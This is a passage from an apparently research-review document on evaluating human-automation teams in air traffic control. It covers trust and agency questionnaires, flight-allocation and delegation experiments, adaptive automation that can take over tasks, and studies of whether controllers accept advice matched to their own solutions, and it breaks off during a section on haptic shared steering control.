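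Some of the verdicts are odd. Both controllers disagreed that teamwork becomes more important with the automation, rating the statement 1 and 2 out of 5, but in interviews afterwards the participants said that it would definitely become more important. Roessingh and Zon nevertheless listed the item as verified. They also validated an item on whether the system helps controllers to intervene when a task goes off course. Their evidence was that the departure planner's radio exchanges became shorter, which could have many other causes.

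Roessingh and Zon published the ratings and the reasoning for every item, and said that the questionnaire needed further validation and reliability testing before anyone used it on its own. They also explained that the controllers who normally talk to each other most sat furthest apart in the simulator, which reduced conversation. EUROCONTROL revised the SHAPE questionnaires in 2007, partly to improve their measurement properties, so these results apply to the original version.

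### Felt control and AI partners

Scales for the sense of agency usually ask people, soon after a task, how much they felt they had caused or controlled the result. Laboratory researchers also measure it indirectly, using people's tendency to judge the interval between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it was. Many researchers interpret a greater shortening as a stronger sense of agency. Neither method establishes who was in control. For example, if the tower assistant displays the order that the controller was about to choose anyway, the controller may feel that they came up with it.

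Newer work on AI partners tries to assess how the machine treats the person. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, argue that reliability and predictability are not enough when goals conflict and nobody has complete information. With support from the US Department of Defense, they are developing a rubric for "responsivity", the ability to anticipate what is needed and respond usefully in varied situations. It has five criteria:

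- **Ability:** the machine has the resources for the task, and says so in time if it does not.
- **Human-centred:** it anticipates the person's needs, and notices when they miss a relevant signal.
- **Collaboration:** it is clear who does what, and the machine takes initiative when appropriate.
- **Contextualisation:** it keeps track of changes in its surroundings and in its own capabilities.
- **Prioritisation:** it puts shared goals, such as a commander's, ahead of the operator's own when they conflict.

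Applying the second criterion would have revealed that the tower assistant cannot detect when a controller has missed a change. The last criterion is harder to reconcile with what controllers want, because a machine could score well for prioritisation by doing what the Swedish controllers would call taking control from them.

Chiou and Lee searched earlier research and found support for all five criteria. The search returned 2,981 titles, 315 of them highly relevant. This support is a reasonable basis for choosing what to ask, but they still planned to test the rubric with participants, so it is too early to know whether a high score predicts better teamwork.

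*Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021) proposes measuring the machine in the same terms as the person. The paper, from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which advises the US government, recommends that an evaluator who assesses a person's attention and judgement also assess how the machine processes information and makes decisions. Its framework has matching lists for human and machine, covering what each brings to the task, how each works during it and what each achieves. A further list covers the team, because good individual results do not guarantee that the two work well together. This list includes "agency shifting", meaning how and when control passes between human and machine and how the team adapts.

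The match is incomplete, as trust appears in the human and team lists but not in the machine's, where the nearest entry is monitoring whether others are dependable. The framework is a catalogue of things to measure, with definitions drawn from earlier research, and Wojton and colleagues do not report a trial of it.

Roessingh and Zon's self-rating form includes a calculation that could serve as a matched metric. Each controller rates their own mental effort and estimates their colleagues'. Suppose one controller reports 60, and two colleagues estimate 50 and 80. The errors are −10 and 20, their squares average 250, and the square root is about 16. A lower figure means the team has a better idea of who is struggling. If an AI system also estimated the controller's mental effort, an assessor could score its estimate the same way as a human colleague's.

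The table shows how far each instrument covers the four questions about a human-AI team:

| Instrument | Authority | Goals | Parallel or in turns | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Svensson and Rönnberg's survey | Taking, delegating and losing control | No | No | No |
| EASA's survey (Berlenga) | Responsibility and takeover by the machine | No | No | Loss of skills, in an imagined case |
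| SHAPE trust index | No | No | No | Changes in trust |
| SHAPE teamwork questionnaire | Tasks, responsibilities and command | Whether the team's goals are clearer | Whether the team's actions are synchronised | Whether the team keeps learning to cooperate |
| Sense-of-agency scales | As the operator feels it | No | No | Only if repeated |
| Responsivity rubric (Chiou and Lee) | Division of tasks | Whether the machine puts shared goals first | Response time only | Whether it learns the operator's preferences |
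| IDA's metrics (Wojton and colleagues) | Roles and changes of control | Shared knowledge of the mission | Timeliness only | How the team learns and adapts |

None of these surveys and rating scales covers whether the human and machine work at the same time or in turns. Their items on goals do not fully measure goal alignment, because an operator who sees only the action the machine chose cannot report how it ranked the alternatives.

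### When trust, felt control and reliance differ

Wojton and colleagues list trust as an attitude and reliance as part of performance. The distinction matters because assessors often use trust ratings to predict whether operators will rely on a machine too much or too little.

In the SATI trials, some controllers left a conflict-detection tool switched off or ignored it because they did not trust it, while others did so because it did not help them. An assessor who looked only at usage would have wrongly concluded that both groups distrusted the tool. The controllers also said that they either trusted something or did not, yet admitted that they monitored some colleagues, systems and pilots more closely than others.

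The Schiphol simulation recorded both ratings and behaviour, although for only one person. The departure planner gave 2 out of 5 to the statement that it was clear which tasks the system did entirely by itself, and 1 out of 5 to having more trust in colleagues when using the automation. The eye tracker recorded the following:

| Share of the departure planner's looking | Automation off | Automation on |
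|---|---|---|
| Arrivals and departures table, shared runways | 48.5% | 37.1% |
| Arrivals and departures table, separate runways | 32.9% | 40.5% |
| Ground controller, shared runways | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| Ground controller, separate runways | 0.1% | 0.5% |

When arrivals and departures shared a runway, the planner checked the table less with the automation on, possibly because the software was doing some of the planning. If so, the planner was relying on a system without clearly understanding which tasks it was doing. The planner also looked at the ground controller far less often, despite reporting no increase in trust. With separate runways, the planner looked at both the table and the ground controller more often with the automation on. A single rating at the end of the day could not have reflected these opposite changes.

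These figures come from one planner in a handful of runs, and a person may look away from a display for reasons unrelated to trust. The figures show that ratings and behaviour can diverge, but not how often. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues found a similar gap between what professionals said about delegating and what they did.

Ratings of felt control can also be misleading. A tower controller who follows a new sequence without noticing that it has changed might give "I was in control" the top rating for a decision they never made. An assessor could look for such cases by collecting the rating straight after each change and comparing it with the eye-tracking record.

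## Air traffic simulations of divided and transferred control

In a simulator, controllers can give work to a machine and take it back, and researchers can log every transfer. Many recent experiments examine whether to divide the work by function or by aircraft.

If designers divide control by function, the machine does the same part of the job for every flight. It might detect conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft that are going to pass too close together, and leave the controller to resolve them. If they divide control by aircraft, the machine handles some flights entirely and the controller handles the rest.

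Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* describes a trial that divided control by function. Eight controllers, each with over ten years' experience, spent three days separating traffic under three conditions, all of which included a conflict-detection tool. In one, they also received solutions from an AI trained on real controllers' decisions, and in another, from a method based on expert judgement. SESAR, the European research programme for air traffic management, said it was too early to give results.

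De Rooij's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, examines division by aircraft. It argues that division by function makes the human and the machine work in series, because the controller has to check each of the machine's solutions, which can take as long as working one out. Division by aircraft lets them work in parallel, with only one of them controlling each flight at a time. But the flights share the same airspace, so the human and the machine need to coordinate whenever their aircraft come near each other.

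### Who handles which flight

EUROCONTROL's centre in Maastricht controls traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany. It is developing a shared airspace in which software would handle routine flights and controllers would keep the complex ones. De Rooij tested this idea at Delft University of Technology with controllers from Maastricht.

Six controllers took part in the first experiment, which de Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024) report in *Flight-Based Control Allocation*. Each worked for 90 minutes and started with a different proposal for dividing the flights between controller and software. They could delegate any flight to the software or take it back at any time. The software kept its own flights 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart and brought them to the right altitude for the next sector. All instructions went by data link, without delay,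 and there was no wind. The researchers logged every transfer and clearance, and asked the controllers to rate their workload every three minutes.

The controllers mostly ignored the proposals and delegated as they saw fit. On average they gave the software 78% of the traffic, with individual averages from 60% to 88%. When asked to estimate the share they had delegated, five were within six percentage points of the logged figure, and the sixth estimated 95% when the logged average was 80%. These self-reports were much more accurate than those of the professionals Ma and colleagues studied, perhaps because it is easier to count delegated flights than to judge a degree of involvement.

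All six controllers wanted to handle complex climbs and descents themselves, and they strongly preferred to delegate simple flights that were only passing through. The log roughly matches these preferences. The software controlled 70% of the flights that entered and left at the same altitude for 95% of their flight time, but it did so for only 50% of the flights that had to change altitude. Three controllers rejected outright the idea of giving the software a whole sector, because they thought the choice should depend on the situation.

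In a later Delft experiment, De Rooij looked for a better way to choose by adding a single flight to snapshots of real traffic and asking controllers how complex that flight was. The controllers disagreed about many flights but reliably picked out the simplest and the most complex. A flight's complexity depended mostly on its possible interactions with other flights, so a level flight could still be difficult if it crossed a busy stream of climbing aircraft.

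The final and most realistic experiment compared two rules for allocating flights, one based on traffic stream and the other on likely interactions with other flights. Controllers preferred the interaction-based rule, which also made the traffic slightly more efficient.

### When the two parties' flights conflict

The hardest case for this design is what de Rooij calls a mixed conflict, in which the controller handles one of the two aircraft and the software the other. The choice of which flights to automate matters because many pairs of aircraft can be mixed. Twenty aircraft make 190 possible pairs, of which 100 are mixed if each party has ten aircraft, and 64 if the software has sixteen and the controller four. Most pairs never come near each other, but if a centre allocated flights at random and gradually automated more of them, mixed conflicts would probably peak when about half the flights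 were automated.

In the first experiment, the software was responsible for separating its own flights from each other, which left controllers to resolve conflicts between its flights and theirs. The advantage is that controllers can follow their own plan, which the software does not know. But they are likely to know less about the software's aircraft in a conflict, and may need time to work out what it is doing before they can move either aircraft.

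Letting the software resolve mixed conflicts causes a different problem. De Rooij's software could only change an aircraft's altitude, whereas a controller can also turn it or change its speed. After the final experiment, de Rooij concluded that the software should be able to give the same instructions as the controller and account in the same way for letters of agreement, in which neighbouring centres settle matters such as the altitude at which flights cross their shared boundary. If a controller expects an aircraft to descend early because of such an agreement, but the software keeps it high to save fuel, the two may create a conflict that neither would have created alone.

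This is limited but useful evidence on goal alignment. Both parties shared the goal of safe and efficient traffic, but they could still interfere with each other because they worked under different constraints.

De Rooij chose simple rules for the software in these experiments so that controllers could easily understand and predict it. The results therefore apply to dividing work with a predictable machine, and might be worse with a learning system whose choices are harder to anticipate.

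### Delegating a flight and taking it back

Experiments on allocation usually assume that a flight can change hands smoothly. Hunger and Theis (2025), in *Importance of Delegation and Redelegation in Human-Autonomy-Teamed Air Traffic Control*, looked at the transfer itself. They work at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), which is developing a "digital controller" to share an airspace with a human one. They distinguish four kinds of transfer:

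| Transfer | Who starts it | Who ends up with the flight | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Controller | Digital controller | Unavailable if the digital controller cannot or may not handle the flight |
| Cancel delegation | Controller | Controller | Takes effect immediately |
| Redelegation | Digital controller | Controller | Urgent; the display gives the reason |
| Request delegation | Digital controller | Digital controller | The controller has to agree first |

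The third, redelegation, is the most worrying. Controllers can decline a request, but redelegation gives them a flight without requiring their acceptance. It happens because the software has met something it cannot handle, so a busy controller may suddenly be responsible for a difficult aircraft that they have not been following.

In autumn 2024, seven working controllers from Germany and Austria tried a prototype at a workshop in Langen, near Frankfurt. They worked in groups of two or three, with one person at the controls while the others watched and commented. Each group went through three scenarios of about five minutes. The radar display worked, but the digital controller did not, so the researchers had assigned the aircraft in advance.

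After each scenario, the controllers rated the prototype on a short user-experience questionnaire, scored from −3 to +3, where anything above 0.8 counts as positive. Average scores on the four items about practical quality ranged from 1.4 for "efficient" to 1.9 for "easy". Those on the four items about appeal ranged from 0.6 for "inventive" to 1.7 for "interesting".

Hunger and Theis claim too much when they conclude that the practical scores prove that the process is user-friendly. The efficiency item had a standard deviation of 1.0 among seven people, so the usual 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 0.5 to 2.3. Controllers in general could therefore hold any opinion from neutral to very favourable. Even unanimity is weak evidence in a group this small. If 65% of all controllers held some view, seven chosen at random would all share it about one time in twenty. The seven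 controllers' answers were also not independent, because they discussed the prototype with each other.

The interviews were less favourable than the scores. Some controllers said the system was not intuitive and took a lot of learning, and that even two clicks to delegate a flight might be too many. Some noticed a redelegation only after looking closely at the display. The tower assistant had the same problem, but it is more serious here because a controller who misses a redelegation doesn't know that the aircraft is now theirs to control.

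The questionnaires also asked when control of a flight should pass between controller and software. All seven controllers expected the software to hand a flight back in an emergency or when it was struggling to resolve a conflict, and five expected it to do so in a mixed conflict. Six would delegate routine tasks, but only one would delegate when overloaded. The sample is tiny, but the answer makes sense, since choosing a flight and checking that the software can handle it adds work when the controller is already overloaded. If most controllers feel this way, a delegate button will do little to reduce their workload during traffic peaks unless they use it beforehand.

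### CODA: automation that watches the controller

CODA, a SESAR project that ran from September 2023 to February 2026, tried to solve this by having software offer or start the transfer. Its assistant is adaptive automation that responds to the traffic and the controller's mental state. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes three modes. In Manual, the assistant monitors and informs. In Proactive-Light, it recommends taking over a task and waits for approval. In Proactive-Strong, it takes the task and notifies the controller, who has a short time to veto the change. The two proactive modes are roughly levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan's scale.

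Three things can trigger a change of mode: the traffic, the number of routine tasks, and the controller's need for support. The software estimates this need from signals such as brain activity and heart rate. It rates each trigger as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), both now and for the near future, and combines the two ratings:

$$S = w_{\text{now}} X_{\text{now}} + w_{\text{predicted}} X_{\text{predicted}}$$

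The weights add up to 1, and the highest of the three scores determines the mode. If that score stays above a threshold for long enough, the assistant moves up a mode. It moves back down only after the score stays below a separate threshold for a set time, which prevents the mode from switching constantly.

Suppose the weights are equal, traffic is medium but about to become high, the task load is medium, and the controller is fresh. The scores are 2.5, 2 and 1, so the overall score is 2.5. If the threshold for Proactive-Strong is 2.4, the assistant can start taking tasks from a controller who shows no need for help. The rule requires a reliable reading of the controller's mental state before it allows this mode, but the reading need not show any strain. Yet in an example from Veyrié and colleagues, the assistant moves to Proactive-Strong when traffic is heavy, there are many tasks, and the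 controller has little capacity left. The rule and the example therefore differ on who should have the work when a controller is busy but coping.

If the software loses confidence in its reading, it leaves Proactive-Strong and may go all the way back to Manual. Veyrié and colleagues regard this rule as the conservative choice, and it does prevent unjustified takeovers. But if a sensor came loose during a traffic peak, the controller could lose the assistance when they needed it most.

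The controller always keeps some tasks, including detecting and resolving conflicts and handling emergencies. The assistant may take on minor tasks, such as preparing a transponder code change. The division of tasks depends on an action's purpose as well as its type. For example, the assistant may suggest a speed change to smooth traffic flow, but not to keep two aircraft apart.

Veyrié and colleagues developed the design in three workshops with a total of eight experienced controllers. The two who reviewed the final version said the five-second veto was "much too short" and that ten seconds would be better and fifteen better still. They also wanted to be able to reclaim a task until the assistant had started it, and to have about five minutes' notice of mode changes. Two people are too few to set a standard, but a simulation could test their figures, whereas EASA's guidance specifies only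 "timely intervention".

### What the CODA trial found

Four controllers tested a CODA prototype in Madrid in March 2025, handling realistic traffic and speaking to people who played the pilots (Bonelli, 2025, *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*). Traffic grew steadily in one scenario, fell in another, and had two sudden peaks in the third.

The design by Veyrié and colleagues transfers only minor tasks, but for technical reasons the prototype transferred whole flights. The trial therefore tested the idea of adaptive transfer more than it tested their design. At the low setting, the controller had to approve each proposal. At the high setting, the software assigned selected flights to the AI, and the controller could take them back.

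Bonelli reports better vigilance and situation awareness, and less stress and fatigue. The controllers considered the allocation logical and found it relatively clear who was responsible for what. Conflicts at peak times decreased, but the number of flights the airspace could handle did not measurably increase.

Mental workload did not change significantly. Bonelli attributes this partly to the controllers still learning the system and having to monitor the aircraft the AI was handling. The second reason undermines the main argument for dividing work by aircraft, which was that controllers would no longer have to check the AI's work. With only four participants, though, the trial could easily have missed a moderate change in either direction.

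An earlier notice by CODA listed workload among the improvements. It covered a workshop and a smaller simulation as well as the Madrid trial, which may explain the difference from Bonelli's results. Bonelli's results are the better guide to the trial itself.

The software's predictions of the controllers' workload and fatigue were reasonably close to what the team expected, but its predictions of stress and vigilance were less accurate and changed too little. An assistant that depends on such predictions could fail to detect when a controller's attention starts to drift. Measurements of the controllers' current state were more reliable, but they leave less time to act.

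Bonelli also combines physiological measurements, questionnaires and system logs into a single index of how well the human and the AI work together, and calls it a strong indicator. An assessor should still look at the three kinds of data separately, because an average could hide a mismatch between ratings and behaviour like the one in the Schiphol simulation.

### Three ways to move authority

Taken together, these projects offer three ways to decide when a flight or task changes hands:

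| | The person delegates | The machine takes | A rule decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Delft's first experiment; DLR's delegation | CODA's Proactive-Strong mode | Delft's final experiment |
| Main advantage | The controller knows about the transfer, having made it | Help can arrive without the controller asking | Both parties can know the allocation in advance |
| Main risk | Delegating adds work, and may come too late | The controller may miss the transfer or have no time to refuse | A simple flight can become complex after the rule has assigned it |

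CODA's assistant also follows rules, but these depend on the current situation and the controller's condition. The kind of rule in the last column assigns a flight by its route or likely interactions, regardless of who is on duty.

Controllers seem to want control over delegation without the work of delegating. In an earlier DLR workshop, they hoped to be relieved of allocating flights but still wanted to be able to change the allocation. De Rooij cites research showing that people tend to keep interesting or challenging tasks even when a machine would do them better. However, a study of 126 professional controllers supported letting the operator change the level of automation rather than fixing it.

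It is less clear whether one rule can suit every controller. Hunger and Theis cite early work by de Rooij and colleagues as evidence that controllers' individual strategies prevent general rules for allocation. De Rooij's later experiment on complexity suggests that a rule may not need to fit each individual. The two findings are compatible if controllers agree about which flights are easiest and hardest but differ about those in between. A rule could then assign the easiest flights to the software and the hardest to the controller, and let the controller decide how to allocate the rest.

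Such a combination seems the most promising of these options. The rule would spare controllers most routine choices, and they could still override it. Takeovers by the machine are harder to justify until someone shows that controllers notice them and can refuse in time. But this judgement rests on separate experiments with different software, traffic and measures. A direct test would have the same controllers use all three arrangements in the same traffic.

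All three also leave the hardest cases to the person. In Delft's first experiment controllers dealt with the mixed conflicts, DLR's digital controller hands back what it cannot solve, and in CODA's design the controller keeps any flight in a suspected conflict. This is understandable while the software is limited, but Bainbridge warned about this arrangement. Drivers of partly automated cars face a similar problem, usually with less time to respond.

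### Rare failures, boredom and consequences

De Rooij deliberately excluded automation failures, so the controllers in the Delft experiments were right to rely on the automation. Excluding failures was reasonable for studying allocation, but it makes the controllers' willingness to delegate weak evidence of whether they would catch a mistake.

Even a simulation that includes failures can provide little evidence of how often they will happen. If a team runs 300 transfers without a problem, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, since the upper 95% confidence limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. At that rate, a centre that made 1,000 transfers a day would have about ten failures daily.

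Staging failures is more informative, and AI4REALNET, the project on power grids, railways and air traffic, has built tools for it. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* describes software that simulates cyberattacks and equipment failures so that researchers can measure how well a system recovers. By September 2025 the project had defined 12 test scenarios and 62 performance indicators for the three fields, and had protocols for measuring operators' workload, trust and user experience. These are plans for testing, and CORDIS gives no results from dispatchers or grid operators. Such results would help show which air traffic findings apply elsewhere.

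Boredom is harder to reproduce in a simulator. A 90-minute run is long enough for attention to fade, but the participants in Delft had a new system to explore and a workload question to answer every three minutes. The MINIMA Consortium's *Evaluation Results* (2018) describes an older SESAR project that used brain activity and similar measurements to detect and counteract lapses of attention while controllers monitored highly automated arrivals. The project addressed the right problem, but an afternoon in a simulator cannot reproduce how hundreds of uneventful night shifts change a person's habits.

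Finally, a mistake in a simulator harms no one. The Swedish controllers whom Svensson and Rönnberg surveyed gave delegation a low priority, yet the six controllers in Delft delegated more than three-quarters of their traffic. The difference may be due to the software, which was reliable and predictable, or to the Delft controllers' ability to take back any flight at once. But they might also have kept more of the traffic if the flights had carried passengers and a court could have asked them to explain their decisions.

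## Tests of whether human and machine pursue the same goal

It is easy to answer yes when an assessment form asks whether human and machine have the same goals. Eschen, Gayraud and Keye-Ehing give a typical reason in *Critical Personality Aspects for Human-Machine Interaction in highly automated Aviation*: controllers and their warning systems are both there to keep aircraft a safe distance apart. But there are usually several safe ways to separate two aircraft, and the shared goal does not determine which is best.

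### How a shared goal can lead to different choices

The following example is invented. Two aircraft at the same altitude will pass too close unless one of them turns. The minimum separation is 5 nautical miles, and three solutions satisfy it. The controller and the software both score a solution by adding the extra miles of flying to a penalty for passing closer than 8 miles:

$$\text{cost} = \text{added miles} + w \times \text{shortfall below 8 miles}$$

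The weight *w* is the number of extra miles a party would accept to gain one more mile of separation. In this example it is 1 for the software and 3 for the controller.

| Solution | Closest distance | Added miles | Cost to the software (*w* = 1) | Cost to the controller (*w* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.2 | 2 | 4.8 | 10.4 |
| B | 7.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| C | 8.5 | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The software proposes A, but the controller would choose B. A has a penalty of 2 + 2.8*w* and B has a penalty of 6 + 0.5*w*, so B is better than A once *w* exceeds about 1.74. When *w* exceeds 4, C is the best of the three. The software and the controller both aim for safe separation with little extra flying and use the same formula, yet the controller would rank the software's proposal last.

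### Three ways to measure alignment

One measure of agreement between the two rankings is Kendall's tau. It is the number of pairs of options that the parties rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Here the parties agree only that B is better than C, so tau is (1 − 2) / 3, or about −0.33. Tau ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

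Another measure is the loss to one party from accepting the other's choice, which shows whether a disagreement matters. If the controller accepts A, the cost on the controller's own scale is 10.4 instead of 7.5, a loss of 2.9. With weights of 1.7 and 1.8, the two parties would still choose differently, but the controller would lose only 0.14 by accepting the software's choice.

The third measure, the acceptance rate, is the share of the machine's proposals that the operator accepts. It is the easiest to collect because it requires only a count, while the other two require knowing how the operator values the options that nobody chose. An assessor may be able to read the software's weight from its design, but has to infer the controller's from past choices. A single choice reveals little, since a controller who picks B could have any weight between 1.74 and 4.

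### Replaying controllers' own solutions

Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst tested perfectly matched advice without building software that could produce it. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes their experiment, which was part of a European project called MUFASA.

Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland, three of them trainees, resolved conflicts by hand in short simulated scenarios. Later the same month they worked through the scenarios again, with advice they believed came from automation. Half of the proposals were actually replays of the controller's own solutions, and the other half were a colleague's different but workable solutions. The researchers rotated the scenarios and renamed the waypoints, and the controllers said afterwards they had not recognised their own work.

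Controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They also responded faster to their own, taking 4.9 seconds on average compared with 5.9 seconds for their colleagues'. Most surprisingly, they rejected about a quarter of the replays of their own solutions (64 of 256, or 61 according to TU Delft's project page, *MUFASA 2*).

Controllers accepted 75% of proposals that exactly copied their own earlier choices and 57% of proposals that were deliberately different, so a 65% acceptance rate for a new assistant in a similar test would be hard to interpret. Traffic mattered almost as much as the match did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of proposals in complex traffic and 57.0% in simpler traffic. Westin suspects that time pressure made them evaluate proposals less thoroughly in complex traffic. A rise in acceptance could therefore mean that the assistant had become better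 aligned or just that the sector had become busier.

The experiment also provides evidence on how long controllers need to veto a proposal. In half of the trials, a proposal took effect after 15 seconds unless the controller rejected it, and in the other half it needed approval. The researchers found no difference between the two, probably because controllers seldom let the time run out. Controllers took 6.9 seconds on average to reject a proposal, so the five-second veto period in CODA's design would often have expired first. The comparison is rough, because the simulation ran at four times normal speed and left out wind and altitude changes.

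### Why controllers rejected themselves

One explanation is that controllers do not always solve the same problem in the same way. In a follow-up study, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn gave 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, the same disguised conflict four times. Ten were consistent every time on at least one of four measures, such as always turning the same aircraft or always passing behind the other one. Controllers were more consistent in their broad strategy than in the details, so a replay that copied an exact heading could differ from what the controller would do next time.

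Asking controllers about their preferences might have misled the researchers. In the simulation, seven participants consistently sent aircraft A behind aircraft B. In the questionnaire afterwards, nobody said they preferred that, and four said they would send B behind A.

When the follow-up retested acceptance, the trainees accepted 14 of 18 proposals in their own style (77.8%) and 12 of 18 others (66.7%), a difference that was not statistically significant. Five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 proposals regardless of style, although two participants said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. An assessor who saw only the 95% acceptance rate might have concluded that the controllers and the adviser were almost perfectly aligned.

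The experienced controllers also saw proposals labelled as coming from either a human controller or automation. They rated the "human" proposals as closer to what they would have done, even though the proposals were the same under both labels. The group was tiny, but the result suggests that similarity ratings can partly reflect what people think of the source.

### MAHALO and the preferred distance

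A later project, MAHALO, replaced the replays with machine learning. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report on 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, though they could analyse only 32. The controllers first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later they supervised software that handled routine tasks and proposed a new heading whenever it detected a conflict. Some proposals followed the individual controller's preferences, some followed the group's, and some came from a model that minimised detours while keeping the aircraft apart. Controllers could accept or change a proposal, and those in Sweden could also reject it.

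The results were mixed. In one Italian scenario, controllers agreed more with the optimised advice than with advice based on their own past solutions. In one Swedish scenario, they clearly preferred the personal and group advice. Westin and colleagues offer two explanations. Six solutions were too few to train a reliable personal model, so the researchers built the models from whatever patterns they could see. The target for closest distance in the optimised advice also differed, at 6.6 or 7.7 nautical miles in Italy and more than 10 in Sweden.

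The clearest pattern concerned that distance, which the parties in the worked example also disagree about. The researchers divided the controllers at each site by whether their usual separation was close to the optimised advice or further from it. In one Italian scenario, when the software stated the distance it was aiming for, the typical controller in the closer group left the distance unchanged, while the median change in the other group was 2.57 miles.

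The pattern is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The groups had only seven or nine members, and the design allowed 84 comparisons between them (seven measures, two scenarios, two sites and three levels of explanation). About four would look significant by chance. The paper reports eleven significant differences, ten of which favour the closer group.

MAHALO also tested whether explanations made controllers more willing to accept advice. The explanations had no significant overall effect, and acceptance was, if anything, lower with them. The fullest explanation included the target distance, which made it easier for controllers to notice that they wanted a different distance. If acceptance falls after designers add explanations, operators may therefore be judging the advice better.

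### Newer ways to match preferences

Researchers have since looked for compromises between the controller's style and the most efficient solution. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) reviews 16 papers. In one of them, Guleria and colleagues compared advice that matched the controller's usual behaviour, advice that minimised travel time, and advice based on a weighted balance of the two. Controllers liked the matching advice best, the balanced advice almost as much, and the fastest solution least. If this result holds up, designers could use balanced advice to gain some efficiency without losing much acceptance.

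Learning an individual's style takes a lot of data, though. According to the survey, Guleria and colleagues recorded over 570 conflicts to model two controllers, and the models predicted only heading changes.

Operators can instead state their preferences. *Leveraging Large Language Models as an Interface to Conflict Resolution* (Berro, Deligiannaki and colleagues, 2025) describes using a language model to filter and rank solutions according to rules written in ordinary language. The model succeeded in most cases, but it was tested on synthetic data rather than with controllers. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a US Air Force research programme with an approach closer to the weight *w*. Its satellite software lets an operator change the relative importance of goals, such as saving fuel and completing an inspection, during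 a mission. In simulation, the software applied the chosen weights and used much less fuel than earlier versions, while still inspecting well. The programme left studies with operators to future work.

A stated weight is easier to check than one inferred from hundreds of conflicts. But the Swedish controllers described preferences that did not match their own solutions, so an operator might set a weight that does not match how they would act. An assessor could test this by asking operators to set the weight, then having them solve a series of conflicts by hand and checking whether their solutions match it.

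The JARVIS trial mentioned earlier could eventually show how advice learned from controllers' decisions compares with advice based on expert judgement. According to ENAC's *JARVIS* (2025), the assistant uses historical data to mimic human reasoning, which is meant to help controllers understand and accept it.

### Does alignment improve the team's results?

MUFASA and MAHALO deliberately matched and mismatched the advice and measured how controllers responded, for instance whether they accepted it and how fast. But neither reported whether matched advice made the traffic safer or more efficient. The effect isn't obvious, because aligned partners waste less time on disagreements, but a partner with different priorities might draw attention to a better solution.

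Eschen and colleagues measured results for a whole team, though their purpose was to study personality. In their simulation, 156 applicants for aviation careers each managed one sector of simplified airspace while automation managed another. The two could ask each other to take or hand over aircraft, and the researchers recorded how far both sectors were from their target numbers. But every request by the automation helped bring traffic closer to the targets, so the study covered only matched objectives. A second version, in which the automation improved its own sector at the applicant's expense, would test conflicting objectives.

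In air traffic control, researchers could run a direct test by giving the same controllers two versions of an assistant that differ only in the weight *w*, then comparing separation, extra flying and workload for the team as a whole. The two weights would need to differ substantially, since the worked example shows that a small difference can change the choice but hardly affect the cost.

### When the machine copies the person's mistakes

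A machine that imitates a controller will also imitate the controller's errors. Westin and colleagues concede this, and note that a match in style is not evidence of a good decision. Imitation also makes the controller less likely to catch the machine's errors. Suppose the controller and the machine each misjudge one conflict in 20. If their errors are independent, both will misjudge the same conflict only once in 400. If the machine is a perfect copy, both will be wrong once in 20, and the controller will see a familiar solution with no reason to question it.

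Westin counts the faster responses in MUFASA as a benefit, and they may well be one when the advice is good. But people may also respond faster because they check familiar advice less carefully. Westin warns that personalised systems can influence acceptance and trust regardless of how well they perform, and the 2025 survey warns against making them too persuasive.

Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, give guidelines based on MAHALO that answer part of the objection. They recommend that the software look for the best solution, adjust it to the controller's preferences where feasible, and explain any departure from them. They advise against making imitation the main objective. They also recommend testing personalised advice against performance targets, however consistent the controllers are.

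Tests of shared goals need to measure acceptance and correctness separately. Suppose two assistants each make 200 proposals, including 20 unsafe ones. Controllers accept 75% of the first assistant's safe proposals and 75% of its unsafe ones, so 15 unsafe proposals get through. They accept 60% of the second assistant's safe proposals and 10% of its unsafe ones, so only two unsafe proposals get through. The second team is safer, even though its overall acceptance rate is only 55%.

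MUFASA could not have detected this difference, because every proposal resolved the conflict and the researchers told the controllers so in advance. A stronger version of the study would include some flawed proposals, half in the controller's own style and half in someone else's. If controllers accepted more of the flawed proposals in their own style than in the other style, the designers would know that matching a controller's style made errors harder to catch.

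## Experiments comparing simultaneous and turn-taking interaction

The controllers in MUFASA and MAHALO saw a proposal, considered it and answered. A driver and a lane-keeping system can steer at the same time instead of taking turns, because a motor can turn the steering wheel while the driver holds it. Engineers call this haptic shared control ("haptic" means by touch). The driver feels the automation's steering as a force and can follow it or resist it.

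### Two parties on one steering wheel

Izadi, Bhardwaj and Ghasemi (2020), in *Impedance Modulation for Negotiating Control Authority in a Haptic Shared Control Paradigm*, model the driver and the automation in the same way. Each pulls the wheel towards a target angle, much like a spring, and a stiffer spring pulls harder. Leaving out damping, the inertia of the wheel and the forces from the road, the combined torque (turning force) is:

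$$\tau = K_d(\theta_d - \theta) + K_m(\theta_m - \theta)$$

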